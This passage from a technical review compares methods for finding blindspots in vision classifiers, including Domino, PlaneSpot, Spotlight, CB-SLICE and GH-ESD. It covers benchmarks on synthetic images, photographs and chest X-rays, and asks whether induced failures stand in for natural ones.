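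Spotlight did far worse on the handwritten digits in *CB-SLICE*, where the classifier adds two digits and fails on two planted groups. Its precision-at-10 was at most 0.05, compared with 0.41 to 0.44 for Domino and 0.95 to 1.00 for CB-SLICE. *CB-SLICE* suggests that high loss alone does not distinguish one failure from another. But Spotlight coped with several blindspots at once in SpotCheck, where nearly every high-loss image belongs to one of them. The digit classifiers also made unplanned mistakes, such as reading a 3 as a 2, and Spotlight could have picked out these instead of the planted groups.

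PlaneSpot's lead does not hold on every benchmark either. Yu and colleagues compared it with MCSD, Domino and Spotlight on 886 of the settings built by Eyuboglu and colleagues, and it usually came last.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) simplified the test further in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, using neither images nor a classifier. They generated a table of 200,000 rows with nine yes-or-no features and a column of errors concentrated in chosen groups. They then added a faulty copy of each feature to imitate the mistakes CLIP makes when it labels images. Their method searches these faulty labels for weak groups, which are those with high error rates, defined by a single feature or a pair. Of the 162 possible groups, about 30 were weak.

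Faulty labels hide weak groups by mixing in images that don't belong. Suppose that a share p of the images labelled "hat" really show a hat, and a share q of those labelled "no hat" really show none. If the classifier's error rates on the two sets are e₁ and e₀, its error rate on true hats is

(q e₁ − (1 − p) e₀) / (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.6, q = 0.95, e₁ = 33% and e₀ = 7%, the true error rate is 52%. When most labels were wrong, a search based on the uncorrected rates recovered only a few of the weak groups. Adding the results of a search based on the corrected rates recovered most of them but also produced more false alarms. The formula assumes that the classifier is equally likely to fail whether or not CLIP labelled the image correctly, which Gannamaneni and colleagues found is not always true.

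*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failure* (2026) also varies named features such as lighting and viewpoint, but to examine a classifier directly rather than to test a discovery method. To save effort, it proposes drawing only a carefully chosen fraction of the possible combinations. For example, with seven two-valued features, 16 pictures might stand in for all 128 combinations. This can reveal that a classifier depends on a single feature, such as lighting, but it is poorly suited to blindspots as narrow as those in SpotCheck. A blindspot that fixes six of the seven features covers only two of the 128 combinations, so the chance that any of the 16 pictures falls inside it is about one in four.

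## Tests on photographs and medical images

Tests on real images lack the complete answer key that SpotCheck provides, but they use the kind of images that developers actually work with.

### Domino's results

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests in 2022. Four fifths of their settings use photographs from CelebA and ImageNet. The rest use chest X-rays and electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of brain activity that a network checks for signs of a seizure.

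| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Domino identified the true slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. A slice counts as identified if one of the returned groups has high enough precision, with no minimum recall, so Domino may have missed much of a slice that was counted as identified. The overall figure also depends heavily on correlation slices, which make up 57% of the settings.

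To test the clustering step separately, the researchers gave Domino's mixture model and several other algorithms the same representation. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, the mixture model had an average precision-at-10 of 0.64. GEORGE came second, with about half that.

Domino also tries to name each slice by ranking thousands of phrases. In the photograph settings, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first for 35% of rare slices, 41% of correlation slices and 39% of noisy-label slices. The correct name was in the top ten for about half of the slices or slightly more, but that is less useful because a developer would not know which of the ten phrases was correct.

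Methods often scored higher with simulated predictions than with trained classifiers. Eyuboglu and colleagues attribute this to two factors: simulation allows larger gaps in accuracy, and a trained classifier may have other blindspots.

### Why rare slices are hard and correlation slices are easy

Rare slices were generally the hardest to find, whichever representation Domino used. A subclass that is rare in training is also rare among the images the method searches. If a subclass makes up 1% of a class with 1,000 images, it has ten members, and a method must rank all ten above the other 990 to get a perfect precision-at-10.

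The chest X-ray tests by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. Side views of enlarged hearts were rare in their training data but not in their test data. Using only the images, their version of Domino scored 0.62 on this group and 0.57 on a correlation slice. The comparison is rough because the two slices involve different diseases. Still, it suggests that groups rare in training are not especially hard to find if the method has enough examples to search.

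On correlation slices in photographs, a much simpler method beat Domino. It groups images by their cell in the confusion matrix, which sorts them by true label and predicted class. For a bird detector, the four cells are birds it detected, birds it missed, false alarms, and correctly rejected pictures.

This works because the misleading feature largely determines which images the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that relied only on sky would miss every bird without sky and no other birds, so the cell of missed birds would contain only blindspot images. A classifier that relied partly on sky would still give a fairly pure cell. The table below compares the earlier hypothetical dataset, in which 1,000 of the 5,000 birds have no sky behind them, with a rare slice of 250 penguins. In both cases, the classifier misses 40% of the birds in the blindspot and 5% of the others.

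| | Birds without sky | Penguins |
|---|---|---|
| Birds in the blindspot | 1,000 | 250 |
| Missed birds from the blindspot | 400 | 100 |
| Other missed birds | 200 | 238 |
| Blindspot's share of missed birds | 67% | 30% |

On average, ten missed birds picked at random would include nearly seven from the correlation slice but only three penguins. The answer key also makes the task easier because it treats birds without sky and sky without birds as one slice, so a method can score well by finding either.

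Domino starts from the same cells and also uses each image's position in CLIP's space. This can separate penguins from the other missed birds, but it helps little when most of the cell already belongs to the blindspot. A confusion matrix doesn't show that sky is the problem, however, so a developer would still have to look through the missed birds and notice what they have in common.

### Mislabelled animals, vehicles and birds

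Plumb and colleagues also ran their four methods on the COCO classifiers, which answered questions such as "is there an animal?" and whose blindspots were mislabelled groups of images, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". A smaller test used the OpenImages classifiers, where each blindspot was a kind of bird. They lowered the thresholds from the 0.8 used for synthetic images to 0.5, and to 0.3 for recall on OpenImages.

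| Method | Synthetic images | COCO | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The figures are discovery rates, with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.05. Every method did worse on COCO than on synthetic images despite the easier thresholds, and Spotlight fell from second place to a distant third. This may be partly because the researchers could not tune the methods for each photograph setting, and partly because the classifiers probably had natural blindspots that took up places in the output.

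PlaneSpot's lead over Domino on COCO is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, if we treat the two estimates as independent. On OpenImages, the top three methods are too close to rank. The OpenImages appendix also has small inconsistencies in the number of settings. It gives the total as 49 in one place and 56 in another, and the number retained as 48, but the caption of the results table refers to all 49. The stated 98% success rate matches 48 out of 49.

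As with synthetic images, the methods generally found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them. All four methods also did worse on narrow blindspots, even Spotlight, which had been the exception on synthetic images. One likely reason is that a narrow blindspot closely resembles other images that the model classifies well. To find "elephants with people", a method has to separate them from elephants without people. "Zebras" is an easier blindspot to find because the model misclassifies nearly all the zebras and they look alike. As in SpotCheck, narrow blindspots also contain fewer images, which may explain part of the difference.

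Domino did better than PlaneSpot when a model had a single broad blindspot. PlaneSpot did better with several broad ones, and the two were about equal on a single narrow one. This may be because Domino uses labels and predictions. If zebras are the only blindspot, most of the animals the classifier misses are zebras, so grouping images by label and prediction almost isolates the zebras. Domino loses this advantage if the classifier also fails on dogs.

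PlaneSpot's higher overall score on COCO therefore depends partly on the mix of settings. Of the 65 settings in the main comparison, 39 had two or three blindspots. Domino would probably have come first in a test with mostly single, broad blindspots.

### CLIP or the classifier's own representation

The two research groups seem to disagree about which representation to search. Eyuboglu and colleagues varied the representation while keeping Domino's clustering step fixed. On photographs with trained classifiers, CLIP's representation gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own. Plumb and colleagues found the opposite on synthetic images, where replacing CLIP's representation with the classifier's raised Domino's discovery rate from 0.64 to 0.80 and lowered its false discovery rate from 0.07 to 0.02.

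The type of image is part of the explanation. CLIP was trained on captioned web pictures, which are much more like COCO and ImageNet photographs than like striped squares on speckled backgrounds. Plumb and colleagues favour this explanation.

How the researchers induced the blindspots probably also matters. In the synthetic tests, every label in a blindspot was wrong, which forced the classifier to separate each blindspot in its own representation. A classifier has much less need to distinguish a rare subclass, or a group in which at most 30% of the labels are wrong. In the Domino tests, the classifier's own representation did badly on these two kinds of blindspot.

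The results for correlation slices support this second explanation. Eyuboglu and colleagues found a much smaller gap there between CLIP and the classifier's own representation, even though the images were still photographs. A classifier that relies on sky to detect birds has to encode whether a picture contains sky. Chest X-rays showed the same pattern, with the classifier's own representation being the worst choice for rare and noisy-label slices but competitive with the alternatives for correlation slices.

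The COCO tests combine photographs with completely wrong labels, so the two explanations predict different results. PlaneSpot, which uses the classifier's representation, did at least as well overall as Domino with CLIP. But Spotlight also uses the classifier's representation and did badly, so the clustering step matters too. A cleaner test would give Domino the classifier's representation on COCO, but Plumb and colleagues report that substitution only for synthetic images.

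CLIP's advantage on photographs may not come from its training on text. With trained classifiers, Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between CLIP and BiT, a network trained on large collections of labelled images without captions. Both were trained on a far wider range of pictures than the classifier under test. With simulated predictions, however, CLIP scored 0.57, 9 points higher than BiT.

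Training representations with text seemed more useful for medical data, at least with simulated predictions. On chest X-rays, a representation trained on pairs of images and radiologists' reports scored 0.77, compared with 0.70 for BiT. On EEG recordings, one trained with neurologists' reports scored 0.70, compared with 0.53 for a seizure classifier's representation.

### Three kinds of failure in chest X-rays

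In 2026, Liu and colleagues induced all three types of failure in chest X-ray classifiers and tested whether written reports and metadata could help find them. The correlation slice involved collapsed lungs and support devices, and the rare slice involved enlarged hearts seen from the side. For the noisy-label slice, they trained a classifier to detect any abnormal finding and flipped the labels of 30% of the positive images taken from the front.

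They converted the metadata into short phrases, represented images and text with BioMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, and ran Domino's clustering step on the result. The table shows the average precision-at-10 for five of the seven combinations they tried. The last row is a baseline without clustering. It gives the share of all misclassified images that have the attribute in question, such as a frontal view.

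| Information used | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Images and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Images, reports and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The metadata include the angle of the X-ray, which defines the rare slice, so their score of 0.91 on that slice is less impressive than it looks. All three sources together did worse than reports and metadata on both rare and noisy-label slices, perhaps because the researchers weighted them equally.

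Noisy labels were the hardest case relative to the baseline, and only three of the seven combinations beat it. The baseline is high partly because most chest X-rays are frontal views, so many errors would be on frontal views whatever their cause. Liu and colleagues report that the flipped labels raised the error rate on negative images. Those errors outnumbered the errors in the intended group and made the clusters unstable. With metadata alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid group. All the combinations improved when the researchers raised the intended group's share of the test set from 20% to 30%.

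To explain each group, the researchers looked for words that were more common in the text for misclassified images than for correctly classified images of the same class. These words included "tube" and "line" for support devices, and "lateral" for side views. For the noisy-label slice, the typical word was "portable", which is a useful clue only to someone who knows that X-rays from portable machines are usually frontal views.

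### Planted failures and known biases

Recent papers often use both planted blindspots and biases that were already in a dataset. Which kind they use affects how much the researchers control and how many groups they can test.

| Benchmark | Origin of the known failures |
|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues' settings; COCO and OpenImages tests; Liu and colleagues' X-rays | Planted for the test |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | Planted for the test: one rare group and one confounded group |
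| NICO++ | Planted by linking categories to contexts |
| Waterbirds and MetaShift | Confounding that earlier researchers built into the dataset |
| CelebA, in its usual form | Associations already present in the photographs |
| Zhang and colleagues' object detection benchmark | Errors of ordinary detectors, grouped by experts |

*CB-SLICE* (2026) plants failures in digit images and uses Waterbirds, MetaShift and CelebA for its other tests. The next table gives precision-at-10 on these three datasets, with a concept bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together.

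| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Domino | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Spotlight | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Random errors from one class | 0.53 | 0.72 | – |

The last row, which is not in the paper, is an estimate of what a confusion matrix would score, based on the accuracies and group sizes that the paper reports. On Waterbirds, for example, about 79% of the misclassified landbirds are on water and about 28% of the misclassified waterbirds are on land, for an average of 0.53. CB-SLICE scores well above this estimate on both datasets, but Domino is only slightly above it on Waterbirds, and HiBug2 and Spotlight are below it on both.

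CB-SLICE also had more information than most of its competitors. Its model learned from annotations that included the background in Waterbirds and hair colour in CelebA, both of which help define the true groups. HiBug2 received the same kind of annotations, so having them doesn't guarantee a good score. The CelebA results are harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about one of the groups. It lists women with heavy makeup as a true error group, but its accuracy figures show that the models were less accurate on women not wearing lipstick.

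Domino has a perfect precision-at-10 on Waterbirds in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, but *CB-SLICE* reports 0.53 to 0.72 for Domino across three types of model. The mix of images probably accounts for much of the difference. The official validation and test sets divide each class about evenly between the two backgrounds. *CB-SLICE* rebuilt the validation set to match the training data, which left 44 waterbirds on land among 3,696 images. It also had Domino return four groups, while CB-SLICE returned ten and so had more chances of a good match.

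Zhang and colleagues took most of their comparison scores from the original papers. The table shows precision-at-10 for GH-ESD and four other methods, including ViG-FACTS, a variant of FACTS that also uses the location of the relevant features in the image. NICO++ contains photographs of six broad categories, such as mammals and plants, in six contexts, such as grass and dim light. The percentages show how strong the planted link between category and context is.

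| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| ViG-FACTS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

In this form, Waterbirds no longer separates the best methods, because four of the five have a perfect score, but NICO++ still does. Domino scores 1.00 on Waterbirds but only about 0.25 on NICO++, even though the researchers chose training settings that increase a classifier's reliance on context. With six categories and six contexts, NICO++ may have many more true groups to find than the two in Waterbirds.

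GH-ESD's score on NICO++ also depends on how it matches images to descriptions. It normally uses a model that handles both images and text to check whether a description fits an image, and scores 0.69 at the strongest correlation. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared images and descriptions by their positions in a shared space, as CLIP does, the score fell to 0.51, but matching 1,000 images took a tenth of a second instead of ten seconds.

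High precision among the top ten images does not guarantee that a group will help fix the classifier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the final layer of a CelebA classifier on both images that closely matched the discovered groups and images that did not. Accuracy on the worst group was 88% with GH-ESD's groups, 83% with Domino's and 60% with those from FACTS, although Domino and FACTS had the same precision-at-10 on this dataset.

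Their benchmark for object detectors uses naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. On its 21 detection groups, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.28 for an adapted version of FACTS. When HiBug2 used the same language model as GH-ESD, the two were almost equal on the top five images (0.77 and 0.78), but GH-ESD still scored clearly higher on the top ten and top 20. Much of its success came from descriptions that the language model generated from the task alone, without using the dataset. Those descriptions scored 0.62 by themselves, almost as much as HiBug2.

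## Whether induced blindspots stand in for natural ones

Developers want to find the blindspots that arise by accident in their own models. Tests with induced blindspots help them only if the following inference holds:

1. A discovery method finds blindspots that researchers induced.
2. Induced blindspots resemble natural ones in whatever affects discovery, chiefly their size, how badly the classifier does on them, and where their images lie in the representation.
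3. The method will therefore find natural blindspots too.

The experiments measure the first premise, but the second is an assumption. Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether blindspots induced with wrong labels differ from natural ones. The conclusion can also vary in strength. The strongest version is that a method's discovery rate on induced blindspots predicts its rate on natural ones. A weaker version is that the rate predicts only whether the method will beat another on natural blindspots. The weakest is that whatever makes induced blindspots hard to find, such as being narrow, also makes natural ones hard to find.

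### The case for relying on induced blindspots

To learn whether narrow blindspots are harder to find, researchers have to vary how narrow a blindspot is while keeping everything else fixed. They can't do this with natural blindspots, so if a model's narrow blindspots also happen to be its mildest, they can't tell which property made them hard to find. With induced blindspots, researchers can choose the number and the narrowness separately.

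Some ways of inducing a blindspot copy the causes of natural ones. Nearly all the errors documented in the survey by Eyuboglu and colleagues came from misleading correlations or rare kinds of images, and researchers can reproduce both by choosing which images to train on.

The best evidence that results carry over is that three findings from SpotCheck's synthetic images recurred on COCO photographs. PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map still worked, methods still found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them, and narrow blindspots were still harder to find. Plumb and colleagues conclude that such trends may hold in a wider range of realistic settings. But they induced the blindspots with wrong labels in both experiments, so neither tested whether the trends hold for natural failures. The discovery rates did not carry over even from synthetic images to photographs, and the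 researchers warn against using synthetic rates as estimates for realistic images.

### Wrong labels and severe failures

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that annotators rarely mislabel every image of one kind. They used wrong labels to induce blindspots because the alternatives they tried often failed. Using wrong labels is also defensible because a discovery method never sees the training labels. It receives the trained classifier and a set of correctly labelled images, so the cause of a failure matters only if it affects the classifier's behaviour or representation.

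Severity is one such effect. SpotCheck's networks fail on nearly every image in a blindspot, while many natural failures are partial. Suppose a blindspot contains 50 of 1,000 images, and the classifier misses 5% of the other 950. If it misses all 50, about half of its errors come from the blindspot. If it misses only 15 of them, the share falls to about a quarter. The 35 images it gets right have the same label and prediction as correctly classified images outside the blindspot, so a method that groups images by their errors is unlikely to include them.

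Wrong labels may also favour methods that search the classifier's representation, such as PlaneSpot and Spotlight, because training on those labels forces the network to separate the mislabelled images in that representation.

But any gap in accuracy implies some separation, as Sohoni and colleagues argued, and a short calculation shows how much. Take two groups of images from the same class, A and B, and let R be the region of the representation in which the final layer gives the right answer. Each group's accuracy is the share of its images that fall in R, so

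|accuracy(A) − accuracy(B)| = |P_A(R) − P_B(R)| ≤ max_T |P_A(T) − P_B(T)|

Here P_A(T) is the share of A's images that fall in a region T, and the maximum is over all regions. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. A gap of 20 percentage points guarantees only that the distance is at least 0.2, whereas the near-total failures in SpotCheck guarantee that it is close to 1. Even then, a clustering algorithm may miss the boundary if the groups lie side by side.

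This guarantee comes from the severity of the failure, whatever its cause. Wrong labels would add an advantage only if they separated a group more than an equally severe natural failure does. The evidence on this is mixed. Domino's results with different representations fit the objection, but those tests also used very different images. And Spotlight did badly on COCO even though it searches the classifier's own representation.

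A direct test would induce the same blindspot in two ways, match the accuracy gaps, and compare the resulting representations. Plumb and colleagues tried several ways of inducing the same blindspots, but they reported only how often each succeeded.

### Where documented blindspots appear

Natural blindspots can be separate from other images in a classifier's representation, without any deliberate mislabelling. Plumb and colleagues took models trained in the ordinary way and examined classes where earlier papers had documented blindspots. They could see eight of the nine blindspots on their two-dimensional maps, which were coloured by the model's confidence.

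| Class | Documented blindspot | On the map |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Men | Clearly visible |
| Hog | Hogs that are not pink | Visible |
| Baseball glove | No people | Visible |
| Tie | With cats | Visible |
| Tie | No people | Visible, in several groups |
| Cup | No dining table | Visible, in several groups |
| Tench | Nobody holding the fish | Visible, but the description is too broad |
| Frisbee | No dogs or people | Scattered outliers |
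| Tiger cat | No close-up of the face | Not visible |

The blond men are a useful case because Sohoni and colleagues had reported that GEORGE could not find them effectively without another model's representation. On this map, the classifier's own representation was enough to distinguish them from blond women. But the researchers knew which groups to look for, and a person can recognise a pattern that an algorithm would miss.

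Many of the natural blindspots had shapes that some methods may handle poorly. The network also did badly on black-and-white photographs of baseball teams, which formed a small cluster. Plumb and colleagues expect small clusters to cause trouble for methods that use decision trees or linear models, and scattered images such as the frisbees for methods that use Gaussian clusters.

The cup and tie examples also differ from SpotCheck. The researchers had to combine several groups of images to arrive at "ties without people", whereas on SpotCheck, methods often merged blindspots that should have stayed separate. Dividing the images into more and smaller clusters might therefore raise a method's SpotCheck score, but it would leave developers with more fragments of each natural blindspot to piece together.

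### Blindspots missing from the answer key

The maps also showed weaknesses that the earlier papers had not reported. In the blond-hair class, the network's average confidence was only 50% for blond women playing sports. If this is a real blindspot, a test that lists blond men as the only blindspot would count finding it as an error.

SpotCheck's synthetic images largely avoid this problem. So does the object detection benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which keeps only the errors in expert-defined groups. But annotators had to spend 1,500 person-hours checking errors that four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, had made on more than 12,000 images.

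The benchmark also allows a rough comparison with planted failures. FACTS did perfectly on Waterbirds, but an adapted version did badly on these natural errors. The change of task may explain much of the drop. FACTS works on whole images, so Zhang and colleagues counted an image as an error if the detector got any object in it wrong. This discards the mistake's location, which a method needs when the failure involves only one of several bicycles.

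### A test on natural errors

Researchers can evaluate a method without a list of known blindspots by checking each blindspot it finds against the model. Johnson and colleagues, the same four people who had developed SpotCheck and PlaneSpot, did this in 2023.

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs without altering the data to create errors. From the objects that the network recognised at least half the time, they randomly chose five: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. They used the top four sets of images that Domino and PlaneSpot each returned for every object. For comparison, they added four random samples of the network's errors per object, making 60 sets.

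Each of the 15 participants saw 12 sets and, for each one, described a group of images on which they thought the network did badly. They didn't know which method had produced the sets. Three people described each set. To check a description such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP to rank the test photographs of giraffes by similarity to it. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched, without knowing which method had led to the description. This yielded enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

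The main check applied the 20-point threshold to the gap between the matching images and 100 typical photographs of the object. A second check used all photographs of the object for comparison. A third also used all of them, but its search ranked photographs by how much better they fitted the description than they fitted the object's name alone. This ranking reduces a problem with plain search, which can return very typical giraffes and no zebras when giraffe photographs are searched for "giraffe and zebra".

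| Images shown | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, changed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |

The order is the same in every column, but in the main check only Domino differed significantly from random errors. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059), and PlaneSpot's lead over random errors could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Domino stayed significantly ahead of random errors when the threshold was varied between 10 and 40 points, but PlaneSpot was significantly ahead of them only at 30 points.

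These tests probably understate the uncertainty because they appear to treat the descriptions as independent. Each method supplied only 20 sets, and three descriptions of the same set are likely to be right or wrong together. The group sizes in the appendix also add up to 138 descriptions instead of 136, though a difference of two could hardly explain Domino's lead over random errors.

Domino's result supports a modest form of the inference, since a method that had done well on induced failures also helped people describe natural ones. The descriptions based on its output still needed checking, because more than a quarter were wrong. The study also could not measure how many of the network's blindspots Domino missed, and it left out descriptions with fewer than 15 matching images, which may include many of the narrow blindspots that are hardest for methods to find.

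### Why the ranking changed

PlaneSpot did better than Domino overall on induced COCO blindspots, but worse on natural errors. Neither difference is statistically secure, and the two experiments measured different things, so the reversal is only weak evidence that inducing blindspots with wrong labels favoured PlaneSpot, which searches the classifier's own representation. A method's discovery rate falls when it misses blindspots, whereas the user study measured only whether people's descriptions were correct. A method could therefore do well in the user study by helping people describe one large blindspot accurately, even if it missed all the others.

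The models also differed. PlaneSpot's lead in the induced tests depended partly on how many of the models had several blindspots. The network in the user study recognised many individual objects instead of making one broad classification, and nobody knows how many blindspots it had.

The checking procedure may also have helped Domino. Both Domino and the search for matching photographs used CLIP, so the search may have tended to return images close to those in Domino's sets, on which the network often failed. The researchers checked by hand that each image matched its description, but CLIP determined which images they looked at. The comparison would be fairer if Domino and PlaneSpot used the same representation and the search for matches used an unrelated model.

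### When a coherent set misleads

The user study also tested the assumption that a set is informative if its images clearly belong together. For sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that fitted a description was almost unrelated to whether the description was correct (rank correlation 0.06). Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions for these two methods.

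Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the methods search for errors. A set may contain only the misclassified images from a group that the network usually classifies correctly, like the unrepresentative photographs of zebras with people in Plumb and colleagues' example. SpotCheck can hardly expose this weakness, because when a classifier fails on nearly every image in a blindspot, even a biased selection of those images gives a fair idea of its accuracy on the whole blindspot.

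People also have to agree on what a set of images shows. All three participants described one PlaneSpot set as broccoli on pizza, but they agreed on only 25% of the sets from the two methods. The scores for induced blindspots don't measure this agreement.

### Checking discoveries on new images

Johnson and colleagues took their matching photographs from the test set that the methods had already searched. Some later systems generate new images instead. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAIA, a language-model agent that investigates which features a vision model relies on. To test the explanation that a model recognises teddy bears best in classrooms, for example, SAIA has an image generator produce pictures of teddy bears inside and outside classrooms, then compares the model's scores. If the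 scores are too similar, SAIA revises its explanation and repeats the test. Most runs took two to four rounds.

This check doesn't require known failures, but the researchers still used induced ones to measure how well SAIA worked. They built 130 models, each of which lowered its score for an object if a chosen feature was missing. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better than those of agents without the self-check. Ten further models relied on two features each. SAIA found both features in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. In the latter case, it probably stopped looking after finding the first.

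SAIA did worse when the planted reliance contradicted common associations, as in an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. The researchers suspect that the language model's expectations interfered. An induced failure can therefore also be harder to find than a natural one if a method relies on general knowledge of what tends to occur together.

The team then applied SAIA to two widely used models. It found that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Scores on generated images supported both findings. Photographs would strengthen the evidence, because the generator may change more than the intended feature. For example, removing a crosswalk from the prompt might also change the camera angle or the size of the pedestrian.

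Researchers studying models that handle both images and text face the same choice between planted and natural failures. In *Symbal*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026) looked for recurring errors in machine-written captions, such as reports that diagnose an enlarged heart whenever an X-ray shows a pacemaker. They considered it impractical for people to annotate such patterns across thousands of images, so they inserted known errors into 420 sets of captioned images. Their method identified the planted pattern in 63.8% of the sets, nearly four times as many as the next-best method. They also ran it on unaltered captions from four models and report that it accurately found natural errors.

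Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, looked for failures without planting any. They used 1,000 COCO photographs to train one model to ask questions that another would answer wrongly. The trained questioner caused errors on 47.6% of its valid questions, compared with 32.2% before training. A separate model judged the answers. The researchers report that their human study confirmed the improvement, but people agreed with the judge's verdict in only 75% of the cases they checked, so the exact rates are uncertain.

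A high error rate also did not mean that the failures found were varied. When Jain and colleagues removed the rewards for asking diverse questions, the error rate rose to 66.7%, but the questions became repetitive and covered fewer skills. Their results by skill are also biased, because the questioner had learned to choose difficult questions. The tested models got roughly half of the questions on sign recognition wrong, but a fresh sample of ordinary questions about signs would give a better estimate of how often the models misread them.

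*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) showed that researchers can run controlled comparisons on natural failures too. They altered the image, the text or both, and tested eight models on every combination. If a model failed only when both had changed, they attributed the failure to the two changes together. This check ruled out 22.5% of the suspected joint failures. Between 88.8% and 94.6% of the confirmed failures were genuine according to human labels. But each was a failure on a single altered example, so finding a blindspot would still require identifying what a group of them had in common.
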